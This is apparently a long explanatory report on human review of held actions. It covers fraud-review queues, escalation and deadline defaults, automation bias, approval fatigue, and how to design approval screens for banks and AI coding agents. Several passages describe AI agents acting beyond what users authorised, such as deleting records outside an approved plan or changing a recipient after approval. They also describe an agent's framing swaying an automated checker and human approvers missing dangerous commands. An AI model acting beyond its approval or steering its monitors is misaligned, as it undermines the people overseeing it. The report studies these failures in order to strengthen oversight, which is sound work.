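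A moving cut-off is dangerous if risk and congestion rise together. In a model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer who weighs the harm from delay checks fewer items as the queue grows. When risky drafts became more common in one of their examples, the risk at which checking was worthwhile rose from about 11% to 33%. A wave of fraud would likewise fill the bank's queue and raise the cut-off just as payments became more dangerous. Criminals could cause this by sending hundreds of odd-looking small payments before a large one. The bank can protect itself by always reviewing payments above a set level of risk, and calling in more staff when those payments alone fill the queue.

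### Whose case comes first

The cμ rule, a classic scheduling rule, ranks cases from highest to lowest by a score, which is the cost of an hour's delay multiplied by the number of such cases a reviewer could finish in an hour. Suppose delay costs a house buyer £60 an hour and his case takes 12 minutes to review, while delay costs another customer £10 an hour and her case takes three minutes. His score is 300 and hers is 200, so he goes first. If his case took 20 minutes, his score would be 180 and she would go first.

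The rule works less well when the harm from waiting changes unpredictably, as when a patient's condition worsens or a harmful video suddenly attracts a million viewers. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that reviewers can do better by leaving a new video briefly, reviewing something else, and returning only if the video is spreading. In a simulation using real YouTube viewing figures and invented probabilities that each video broke the rules, this approach prevented as many harmful views as existing methods with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, which employs a very large number of reviewers.

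A bank should start with urgent payments that are probably honest, because a held payment can't reach a fraudster but the delay hurts honest customers. Platforms have more reason to start with likely violations, since a post can still be visible while it awaits review. However, a bank that releases payments automatically at the deadline has to review the likely frauds before then.

Any priority order can leave some cases waiting all day. A £40 birthday present will always rank below a house deposit, so the software should raise a case's priority as it ages or set a maximum wait.

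The bank can also choose which reviewer gets each case. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trained a system to predict when each of nine simulated fraud analysts would be wrong. It then assigned alerts to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit, which reduced the cost by 8.4% on average. Real analysts may be harder to predict. The system can learn from records in which only one analyst judged each case, which a bank is likely to have.

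### An escalation policy

Even a well-staffed queue contains cases that nobody picks up or that the first reviewer can't decide. An escalation policy for the invented bank might look like this:

| Time since the hold | Who must act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| At once | First reviewer | Releases or refuses the transfer, or passes on a case she can't decide |
| 30 minutes | Backup reviewer | Takes over any case that nobody has opened |
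| 2 hours | Senior fraud manager | Decides the case and can call in more staff |
| One hour before the final deadline | Duty manager | Makes the last human decision |
| Final deadline | Software | Applies the default outcome |

Time limits have to fit the staffing. If reviewers take cases in order of arrival, about a quarter of cases will wait more than 30 minutes with a team of four, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 with a team of five. With four reviewers, the backup would receive about 75 cases a day and would need help handling them.

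Escalation also has to give someone the case and the authority to decide it. Cloudflare's sample program schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24, but the escalation only writes "Escalating to manager" in a log. If a developer copies the sample without adding a real handover, the log will record an escalation that no manager has been told about.

### If nobody answers

At the final deadline, the software can refuse the action, keep holding it, or let it proceed. Holding it only postpones the outcome until somebody decides or the person affected gives up.

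Federal law lets American gun dealers complete a sale by default if a background check produces no answer within three business days, though some dealers choose to wait longer. *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), from Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts 261,312 checks that missed the deadline in 2019. That year, the FBI's checking system referred 2,898 cases to federal agents to retrieve a gun from a buyer it should have refused, according to *Fast Facts* (2021) from NSSF, the firearm industry's trade association. NSSF points out that this is 0.01% of all checks, but the share of late checks, about 1.1%, is a better measure of the default. Congress has since given investigators more time for some riskier cases, and sales to certain buyers under 21 may have to wait ten business days, according to the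 Department of Justice.

The NCA's consent scheme has a similar default. According to Gambling Commission guidance, casinos may continue dealing with a customer if the agency has not refused within seven working days. A refusal can block the transaction for another 31 calendar days. The default stops an overworked agency from freezing money by failing to reply, but it may also let criminal money through when an investigation is slow.

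If nobody has reviewed a held transfer by the deadline, whether the bank should release or refuse it depends on the fraud risk. At an 11% chance of fraud, releasing the transfer costs £220 on average, while refusing it costs £44.50 in harm to honest customers. At a 1% chance, releasing it costs £20 and refusing it £49.50. The costs are equal at about 2.4%, so the bank could release transfers below that level and refuse those above it, leaving the money in the customer's account. Refusing a transfer without human review may count as a solely automated decision, and the law limits how long the bank can postpone the choice.

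In medical care, a request should rarely be refused just because nobody reviewed it in time. If an insurer misses the deadline on a treatment request, approving it risks only the insurer's money, while refusing it puts the patient at risk. In California, an automatic refusal on medical grounds would also be illegal, because only a clinician may make that decision. But if software stops a prescription because the dose looks fatal, letting it through without review would be reckless. The order should stay on hold while the system calls the prescriber and then another doctor, with deadlines in minutes, because a patient who needs the drug can't wait long.

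Refusing an action when nobody responds in time is easiest to justify for software agents, because an agent can usually propose the action again. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed security specification, recommends refusal when an approval request times out. For actions deferred until more information arrives, it requires refusal by default and forbids letting them proceed. Existing software release tools work similarly. AWS's *Add a manual approval action to a stage* says that a release stops if nobody responds within seven days, and GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* says that a job fails if it isn't approved within 30 days. Refusal is still a poor default for an agent's urgent security fix, which needs a person on call.

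### Nights and weekends

If the bank holds a transfer at 6 p.m. on Friday and its reviewers return at 9 a.m. on Monday, the customer waits 63 hours. A 24-hour deadline would pass on Saturday evening, and the default action would apply before anyone reviewed the transfer. Counting only business days avoids this but makes the wait longer. For example, a US background check on a gun buyer that starts on a Friday morning can run until the end of Wednesday before the dealer may proceed.

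The weekend's cases also delay Monday's. If 100 are waiting when five reviewers arrive, the team can clear only 12.5 of them an hour while keeping up with new cases, so catching up takes the whole day.

Night cover is expensive because small teams are inefficient. A single reviewer who receives 7.5 cases an hour is busy 75% of the time, the same as each member of the daytime team of five, but her customers wait 18 minutes on average instead of two. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. A bank with offices in several time zones can pool its reviewers, and a smaller one might put someone on call only for large or urgent payments.

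### Approvals that arrive late

An approval is based on the facts at the time of review, and these can change before the action is carried out. By the time the bank releases a payment, the customer may have cancelled it, or the police may have reported the payee's account. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats a pending decision as out of date as soon as any fact it depends on changes, even if the fact later changes back, and checks permission again immediately before the action.

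Other designs freeze the request. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the exact action and its details when the agent pauses, so the agent can't get approval for £1,400 and then send £4,100. The agent receives an estimated waiting time and can do other work meanwhile. Because the facts can change while a request is frozen, a system also needs to check them again. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), for example, the system refuses an agent whose permission was revoked during the hold, even if the evidence it was waiting for has arrived.

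When the system rechecks an approved transfer, the transfer still scores above the cut-off, so the same rule would hold it again no matter how often a reviewer approved it. *Right to History* (2026) solves this by marking the resubmitted action as approved. This marker switches off only the rule that caused the hold, and the system still repeats its other checks. A second marker stops the system from reserving the money twice.

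LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, saves an agent's state and waits indefinitely for an answer. LangChain, the company behind it, warns that when the answer comes, the whole step runs again from the beginning. If that step created a payment order before it asked for approval, there will now be two orders. Developers should put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same result as running them once. A payment can be idempotent if it has a unique reference and the payment system ignores a second request with the same reference.

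A unique reference doesn't prevent a double payment if the customer enters the transfer again. Suppose the deadline passes, the bank refuses the £1,400 transfer, and she submits a new order, which gets a new reference. If the first reviewer then approves the original order on a screen opened before the deadline, the builder could receive £2,800. The bank's software has to close the first order permanently when it expires and reject any later answer from the reviewer, so that only the new order can send money.

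## Why reviewers approve what they should stop

Even when there are enough staff and a sound escalation policy to ensure that every held transfer is opened in time, a reviewer may still release a fraudulent one. She might trust the software's assessment over her own (automation bias) or have stopped reading closely after many requests (approval fatigue). She might also see fraud so rarely that she no longer expects it, have too little time to check each transfer, or assume that catching mistakes is somebody else's job. These causes need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who trusts a faulty assessment.

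### Trusting the software

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. They distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence from other sources.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) traces both complacency and bias to attention. People with several things to do pay less attention to whatever the automation seems to be handling well, which is sensible until the automation fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent bias.

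According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
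|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The experiment measured how people respond to advice they have just learned to trust, so its figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

Automation bias can lead reviewers to refuse actions as well as approve them. An AI agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it, so a reviewer who defers to the agent approves. The invented bank's software holds transfers that look suspicious, so a reviewer who defers to the software refuses them, including some from honest customers. If the bank's reviewers release too many fraudulent transfers, automation bias is probably not the cause.

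### When almost every case is harmless

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarer, people learned to give up the search sooner.

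Professionals have the same difficulty. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the session was a test, which may have made them more careful.

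Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggest that when targets are rare, people miss them mainly because they become more willing to answer "nothing there", not because they get worse at seeing. This is a good strategy for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. A reviewer at the invented bank who released every held transfer would be right 95% of the time, but would let through £30,000 of fraud a day.

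As a system becomes more reliable, reviewers may catch a smaller share of its errors, although there would be fewer to catch. The American health-research agency AHRQ warns that if AI rarely makes mistakes, clinicians may become less vigilant over time and miss the few it does make.

Lowering the cut-off also makes fraud rarer in the queue and so easier for reviewers to miss, which the bank's formula doesn't account for. Suppose the bank held 600 transfers a day instead of 300, and the queue included 17 of the day's 20 frauds instead of 15. The share of fraudulent cases in the queue would fall from 5% to 2.8%. If this reduced the reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 70%, they would stop an average of 11.9 frauds a day instead of 12, and the bank would pay for twice as many reviews.

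### One dangerous command in each session

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer more approval requests. Turan had to assume a rate of decline for a simulated reviewer, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured one in people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the company's study of its coding agent, which can be set to ask the user before it runs a command.

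A research vendor recruited and paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

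Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated checker, an AI system that decides whether to block a command, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little to the checker. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands the checker missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

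Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have been hurrying or have expected every request to be safe. The study did not separate these causes.

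Part of the drop may be due to differences in who reached the later requests rather than to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, people who approved everything quickly may have reached their fiftieth request more often than careful readers, which would make the late group more careless from the start.

A catch rate also needs a false alarm rate, because a tester who refused every command would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own work.

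### What users do outside the study

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Its earlier article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. But the same users are clearly willing to say no, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work.

A plan is easier for a user to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language and concerns what she wants, which she knows better than anyone. A request to run a line of code interrupts her in the middle of something else and may concern a detail she has never thought about. But rejecting a plan often means only that she would like the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

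Fatigue can also lead people to remove the approval step. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The study's 13.6% leaves out the users in these sessions, who will catch nothing because the agent never asks for their approval.

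Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade each one for harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Flagged sessions are also not typical of either group.

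### How far the 13.6% applies

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study a week before it began making the automated checker the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Fewer requests suit Anthropic commercially, because customers can leave the agent running for longer. At least one outside critic still finds the study's basic result plausible. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation that the checker protects against instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads.

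The testers were paid to complete an exercise, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer whose own company could lose its customer records. But they also knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

A greater difficulty is that the study measured a different kind of review from the invented bank's. Its testers answered frequent requests about mostly harmless commands while trying to do another job, whereas the bank's four reviewers only review transfers. Each sees about 75 held transfers a day, of which three or four are fraudulent, and can telephone the customer. The 13.6% is a useful warning of how bad an approval step can be, which is how the bank's calculations used it, but it is not a good estimate for trained reviewers of cases that a threshold rule has already selected.

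Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its earlier article. It concedes that handing the job to the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The version it tested at the time missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Some of those actions were in the test because an employee had refused them. In its August article, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

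### Too little time, and too much effort to object

A reviewer with little time has to rely on whatever is quickest to read, usually the recommendation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people with limited decision time stayed closer to an AI system's suggestion. A doctor clearly cannot assess a claim in 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, but the effect of smaller differences in time is less clear. In the paper's own experiment, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics, people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also objected to more correct suggestions.

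The experiment randomly assigned 2,784 online workers to different versions of a checking task. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and marked each figure as right or wrong. Half of the workers also had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This small extra task made them mark fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through.

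Their accuracy did not fall, because they also made fewer needless objections. It was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the adjusted analysis. At the bank, this is not a fair trade because the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious. Releasing a transfer may take one click, while refusing it means a written reason, a telephone call and perhaps a complaint, and each extra step makes it more tempting to release the transfer.

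The workers' success depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of the errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for counting emissions. A bank's reviewer may likewise notice a misspelt company name but miss a well-prepared invoice for work that nobody did.

### Whose mistake it would be

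People feel less responsible for catching a problem when each has reason to think that another person or a system will catch it. The reviewer assumes that the software has checked the payee, the software's designers count on the reviewer, and the manager relies on both. This can happen even when each decision is logged under one person's name.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested a version of this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 for exercises with four correct answers and 2 for those with only one. The researchers randomized whether teachers were told that the suggested mark came from a colleague or an AI system.

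When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks about 1.4 points away from the fair mark. The AI label increased this gap by 22%, or 0.3 points. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no clear difference. Much of the error therefore had little to do with AI. Teachers tended to stay close to the first number they saw, a habit psychologists call anchoring, even when they thought it came from a colleague and had the correct answers in front of them.

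Teachers who considered the AI system responsible for its mark tended to raise a harsh mark by less. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this perceived responsibility accounts for about 47% of the label's effect, and the system's perceived ability for about 73%. The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. The researchers asked about both after the teachers had graded, so some answers may have been justifications for a mark already given. The finding matters most where software recommends refusals, as in insurance, because it suggests reviewers may question a harsh recommendation less if it comes from a machine.

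An organisation can also make agreement the safer choice for its staff. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers are punished for overriding AI decisions* describes research by Kremer, De Véricourt and Nikpayam in which workers often faced a penalty for disregarding an AI recommendation, even when their own decision had led to a better result. A reviewer in such an organisation has good reason to approve, because she shares the blame if she follows a wrong recommendation but bears it alone if she wrongly overrides one.

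Making reviewers accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Money alone had no effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which offered half of the workers a 75p bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth. The sum was small and most people could not expect to win it, so a larger or more certain reward might work.

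### Doctors and officials with wrong advice

The randomised trials come closest to a professional reviewer's situation, because the participants had relevant training and gave the case their attention. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

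Three other doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, including three in which both groups received good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those fell by about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the chatbot, but about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

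In a large European experiment, human reviewers were no more likely to reject an AI system's advice when it was discriminatory. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations about whom to hire or lend to. Some received advice from a fair AI system and others from a discriminatory one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, so they were not simply approving everything. Discrimination is difficult to see in a single case because there is often a plausible reason to refuse any one applicant, and a reviewer may need to compare hundreds of decisions to notice the pattern.

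Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreting X-ray images gave an answer, saw the AI system's answer, and could then change their own. Wrong AI answers reduced accuracy by 4.8% overall and 9.6% among students. Dratsch and colleagues measured a far larger drop, so no single number can describe automation bias. The effect depends on the task, on how much people already trust the system, and probably on whether they form their own view before seeing its answer.

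Health workers can also trust AI too little. Ten of the 57 studies covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* described over-reliance or related biases, but others found that some clinicians dismissed the software's alerts or lost trust in it after seeing an error, even when it was still performing as well as could reasonably be expected.

### When people resist bad advice

People are better at rejecting wrong advice when they can see that nothing supports it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physician saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then revise their own.

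The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the physician had been right and the system was wrong. When the physician thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When she thought at least one did, she kept it in only eight of 23 (35%). These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which wrong answers would seem well supported, so those questions may have been harder in other ways. Even so, the difference is very large.

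Sources can therefore help a reviewer correct her own mistakes, but they can also lead her to adopt the system's mistakes. The same physicians followed correct advice in 77% of cases when a source seemed to support it and in 34% when none did. Removing the sources to protect the physicians from bad advice would probably also have removed much of the benefit of good advice.

Expertise and attitude matter too. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. By contrast, Küper and colleagues found that 223 dermatologists relied fairly little on AI advice, and relied on it more when it was right. In Beck and colleagues' study, the online workers most sceptical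 of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But they also objected more often to correct figures, so simply hiring sceptics would not solve the problem, since at a bank those objections would fall on honest customers.

### Training, warnings and explanations

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong advice still misled them. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

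Warnings have had modest success. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people sorted images of tissue by whether most of the cells were dark or light. The task was easy, and the AI system's errors were noticeable. People followed its mistakes less when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped somewhat. But in the third experiment, people who were warned and used the AI system still made more errors than people who sorted the images without help.

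The evidence on explanations is mixed. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when images showed the basis for each recommendation. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only its conclusion or a list of five possible diagnoses. Written reasoning may help more because doctors can check it against the patient's record, whereas a highlighted area on an image shows which part the software used but not what it concluded from it. Vicente and Matute cite a meta-analysis in which explanations made no significant difference to the joint performance of people and AI.

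In the most encouraging trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two additions together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, but only the traffic light indicated which recommendations to doubt.

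## Designing a review that can change the outcome

The traffic-light colours in the last trial probably helped physicians by showing them which recommendations to doubt. Many approval requests give a reviewer far less information. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioural scientist Tsipursky gives "Continue with agent action" as an example of a request that nobody can judge. Tsipursky would show the reviewer the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the records affected, the money or data at stake, and the consequences.

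### What the reviewer sees

The wording of the approval request has to be exact. "Tidy the customer table" and "delete 48,000 rows from the customer table" could describe the same command, but only the second is likely to make an engineer stop. The screen should also show irreversible steps separately, such as a payment that can't be recalled once the bank releases it.

Most systems present one side of a case. The invented bank's software lists the warning signs that made it hold a transfer, while an AI agent asking to run a command explains why the job needs it. The designer has to add the other side. For the £1,400 transfer, the review could also show that the builder's account has been open for nine years. For the command, it could show that another team used the same table yesterday.

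The screen should also show what evidence is missing. The dermatology physicians kept most of their correct answers when they saw that no source supported the AI system's wrong answer, so a line such as "no invoice seen" may be as useful as anything else the bank can show.

### Facts from the action itself

Suppose an agent describes an email as "quarterly figures for the accountant", but the email is addressed to someone else and has the salary spreadsheet attached. The agent may have attached the wrong file by mistake. A reviewer who reads only the agent's description will approve the email.

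Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, argues that the approval screen should take its critical details from the same structured record that the software will execute. The agent can still explain its recommendation, but it should not be able to change the recipient after approval without a new decision. According to Gervais, the designers of Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft web standard, considered a similar problem, in which a merchant gives one amount to the bank and another to the customer's browser.

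Anthropic had to decide what information to give the automated checker in Claude Code. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary or the output of its earlier commands. When Anthropic added those, the checker got worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The company thinks the longer record gave the agent's framing more room to influence the checker. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

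People don't read as language models do, so this is only a hint about how to design for them. Still, it would be reasonable to show a human reviewer the same two things first, the original request and the action about to happen, and to put the agent's explanation further down, labelled as the agent's.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The order of the facts also matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people for their opinions of four Amazon products. Each participant saw a product's description, then either an AI summary or customers' reviews, then the other. The summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

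Investigating fraud is very different from choosing a dog leash, but the bank can easily put the payment record at the top and the software's summary at the bottom. This order probably matters more when reviewers are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, found that judgements moved towards the AI system's prediction whether or not the system was accurate, and that time pressure strengthened this effect.

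A stricter design requires the reviewer to record a decision before seeing any recommendation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the evidence for this unclear, though it cites a large study by Green and Chen in which people and software together performed better when the person answered first.

Reviewers may not like having to decide before they see the system's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), radiologists who had to make a diagnosis first found the AI system's advice useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw it immediately, though that difference could be due to chance. Those who diagnosed first also rated the advice's effect on their speed much lower, at 2.5 on average compared with 4.2. Finding the advice less useful is not necessarily a problem, since someone who has already reached the right answer needs it less.

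The extra time is a more serious problem. If a first judgement added one minute to each six-minute review, the bank's four reviewers could clear only 34 transfers an hour while 37.5 arrived. The bank would need a fifth reviewer at £400 a day, and it would recover that cost if the change stopped one more fraud every five days.

The bank can hide the software's score from the reviewer, so that she doesn't know whether a transfer was barely over the cut-off or far above it. She will still know that the software flagged the transfer as suspicious, because that is how every transfer gets into her queue.

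### One reviewer or two

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. Suppose each of the bank's reviewers catches 80% of frauds and their mistakes are unrelated. The first reviewer releases three of the day's 15 held frauds, along with about 279 honest transfers. A second review of all these transfers would stop another 2.4 frauds on average, saving £4,800, but would cost about £2,530 in staff time, further waiting and wrongful refusals.

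The bank would gain more by repeating only some of the reviews. Second reviews gain about £2,720 a day in the riskiest third of the queue, where 11% of transfers are fraudulent. They lose about £550 a day in the least risky third, because only 1% of those transfers are fraudulent and one that a reviewer has already approved is almost certainly legitimate.

These calculations assume the second reviewer decides independently. If she sees that a colleague has approved the transfer, she has a reason to approve it too and less reason to check it carefully. She would need to catch about 42% of the frauds her colleague missed to cover the cost of reviewing everything twice.

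In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) describes an extreme case from an earlier pilot of Song's, in which language models carried out a review in stages. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. Human reviewers who anchor on the first answer they see could do much the same.

The bank's software should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer and notes until the second has recorded her own. It could also mix second reviews into the ordinary queue without marking them, so reviewers don't know whether a colleague has already looked at the case. When the two reviewers disagree, the senior fraud manager can read both sets of reasons and decide.

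### Freedom to refuse

Reviewers object less often when objecting takes extra work, so the screen should require the same effort for approving and refusing, such as a one-line reason for each. Tsipursky also wants a visible way to ask a question or pass the case to someone else. Without one, an unsure reviewer has to guess.

A reviewer will be more willing to refuse a payment if a mistaken refusal is easy to undo. If refusing would permanently cancel a customer's house purchase, she will hesitate to refuse all but the most obvious frauds. A mistaken refusal does much less damage if the money stays in the customer's account and the customer can order the payment again after a phone call.

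A manager can undermine the review by questioning a reviewer only about her refusals. It is fairer to check a random sample of released and refused payments and judge each decision on what the reviewer could have known at the time. The manager should not mark her down for refusing a payment for good reasons if it later proves legitimate.

### Approving a plan or each step

An agent may take 60 steps to finish one job. Approving each step would soon tire a reviewer, and Claude Code's users are much more likely to reject a plan than a single command.

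In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally can't edit the user's files until she approves its plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, she can approve the plan and let the agent continue under automated checks, approve it but review each edit, or send it back with changes. Reviewing each edit makes sense if the plan is sound but changes something delicate, such as payment code.

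A plan rarely covers everything that happens. Suppose a user approves moving customer records to a new database, and the new database rejects 200 of them. Deleting those 200 would let the agent finish the job, but the user never approved deletion. The plan should name every irreversible step and set limits on it, such as which tables the agent may change and how many rows. The agent should get the user's approval before doing anything outside those limits.

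*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a more demanding kind of review. Some participants worked through the same sub-tasks as the AI system, in the same order, checking the documents for each, and then saw the system's intermediate answers next to their own. This lets a reviewer find the exact point where she and the system disagree, but it takes far longer than reading a plan, so it would suit only a few important decisions.

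### Tying an approval to one action

European payment law already has a working method for making an approval cover one action and no other. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), someone paying online usually has to prove her identity in two ways, for example with a password and her phone. This produces an authentication code, which she may never see. Article 5 sets out how the code relates to the payment:

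1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee she agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

The bank must also protect the displayed details from alteration, and Article 4 lets it accept each code only once. A code for £1,400 to the builder therefore can't send him £1,500, send £1,400 to anyone else, or pay him twice. Britain has the same rule in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*. The rule applies to the customer's approval of her payment, not the reviewer's later release of it, but the bank can design the release the same way.

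The EU's banking authority, the EBA, has confirmed that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method. One common approach is to calculate a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from the details of the proposed action and store it with the approval. Immediately before acting, the software recalculates the hash from the action it is about to take. If the two hashes differ, the approval is void.

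An approval also needs an expiry time, because circumstances can change even if the payment doesn't. Articles 4 and 5 limit a logged-in customer's inactivity to five minutes but don't set a lifetime for an unused code. Tsipursky suggests that a five-minute permission for one narrow action is easier to audit than one that lasts all afternoon.

An approval needs to be tied to the details of the action, even if it expires quickly. In Tsipursky's example, an employee approves a purchase of machinery, and two minutes later the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The approval is still recent, but it should lapse because she approved a different order.

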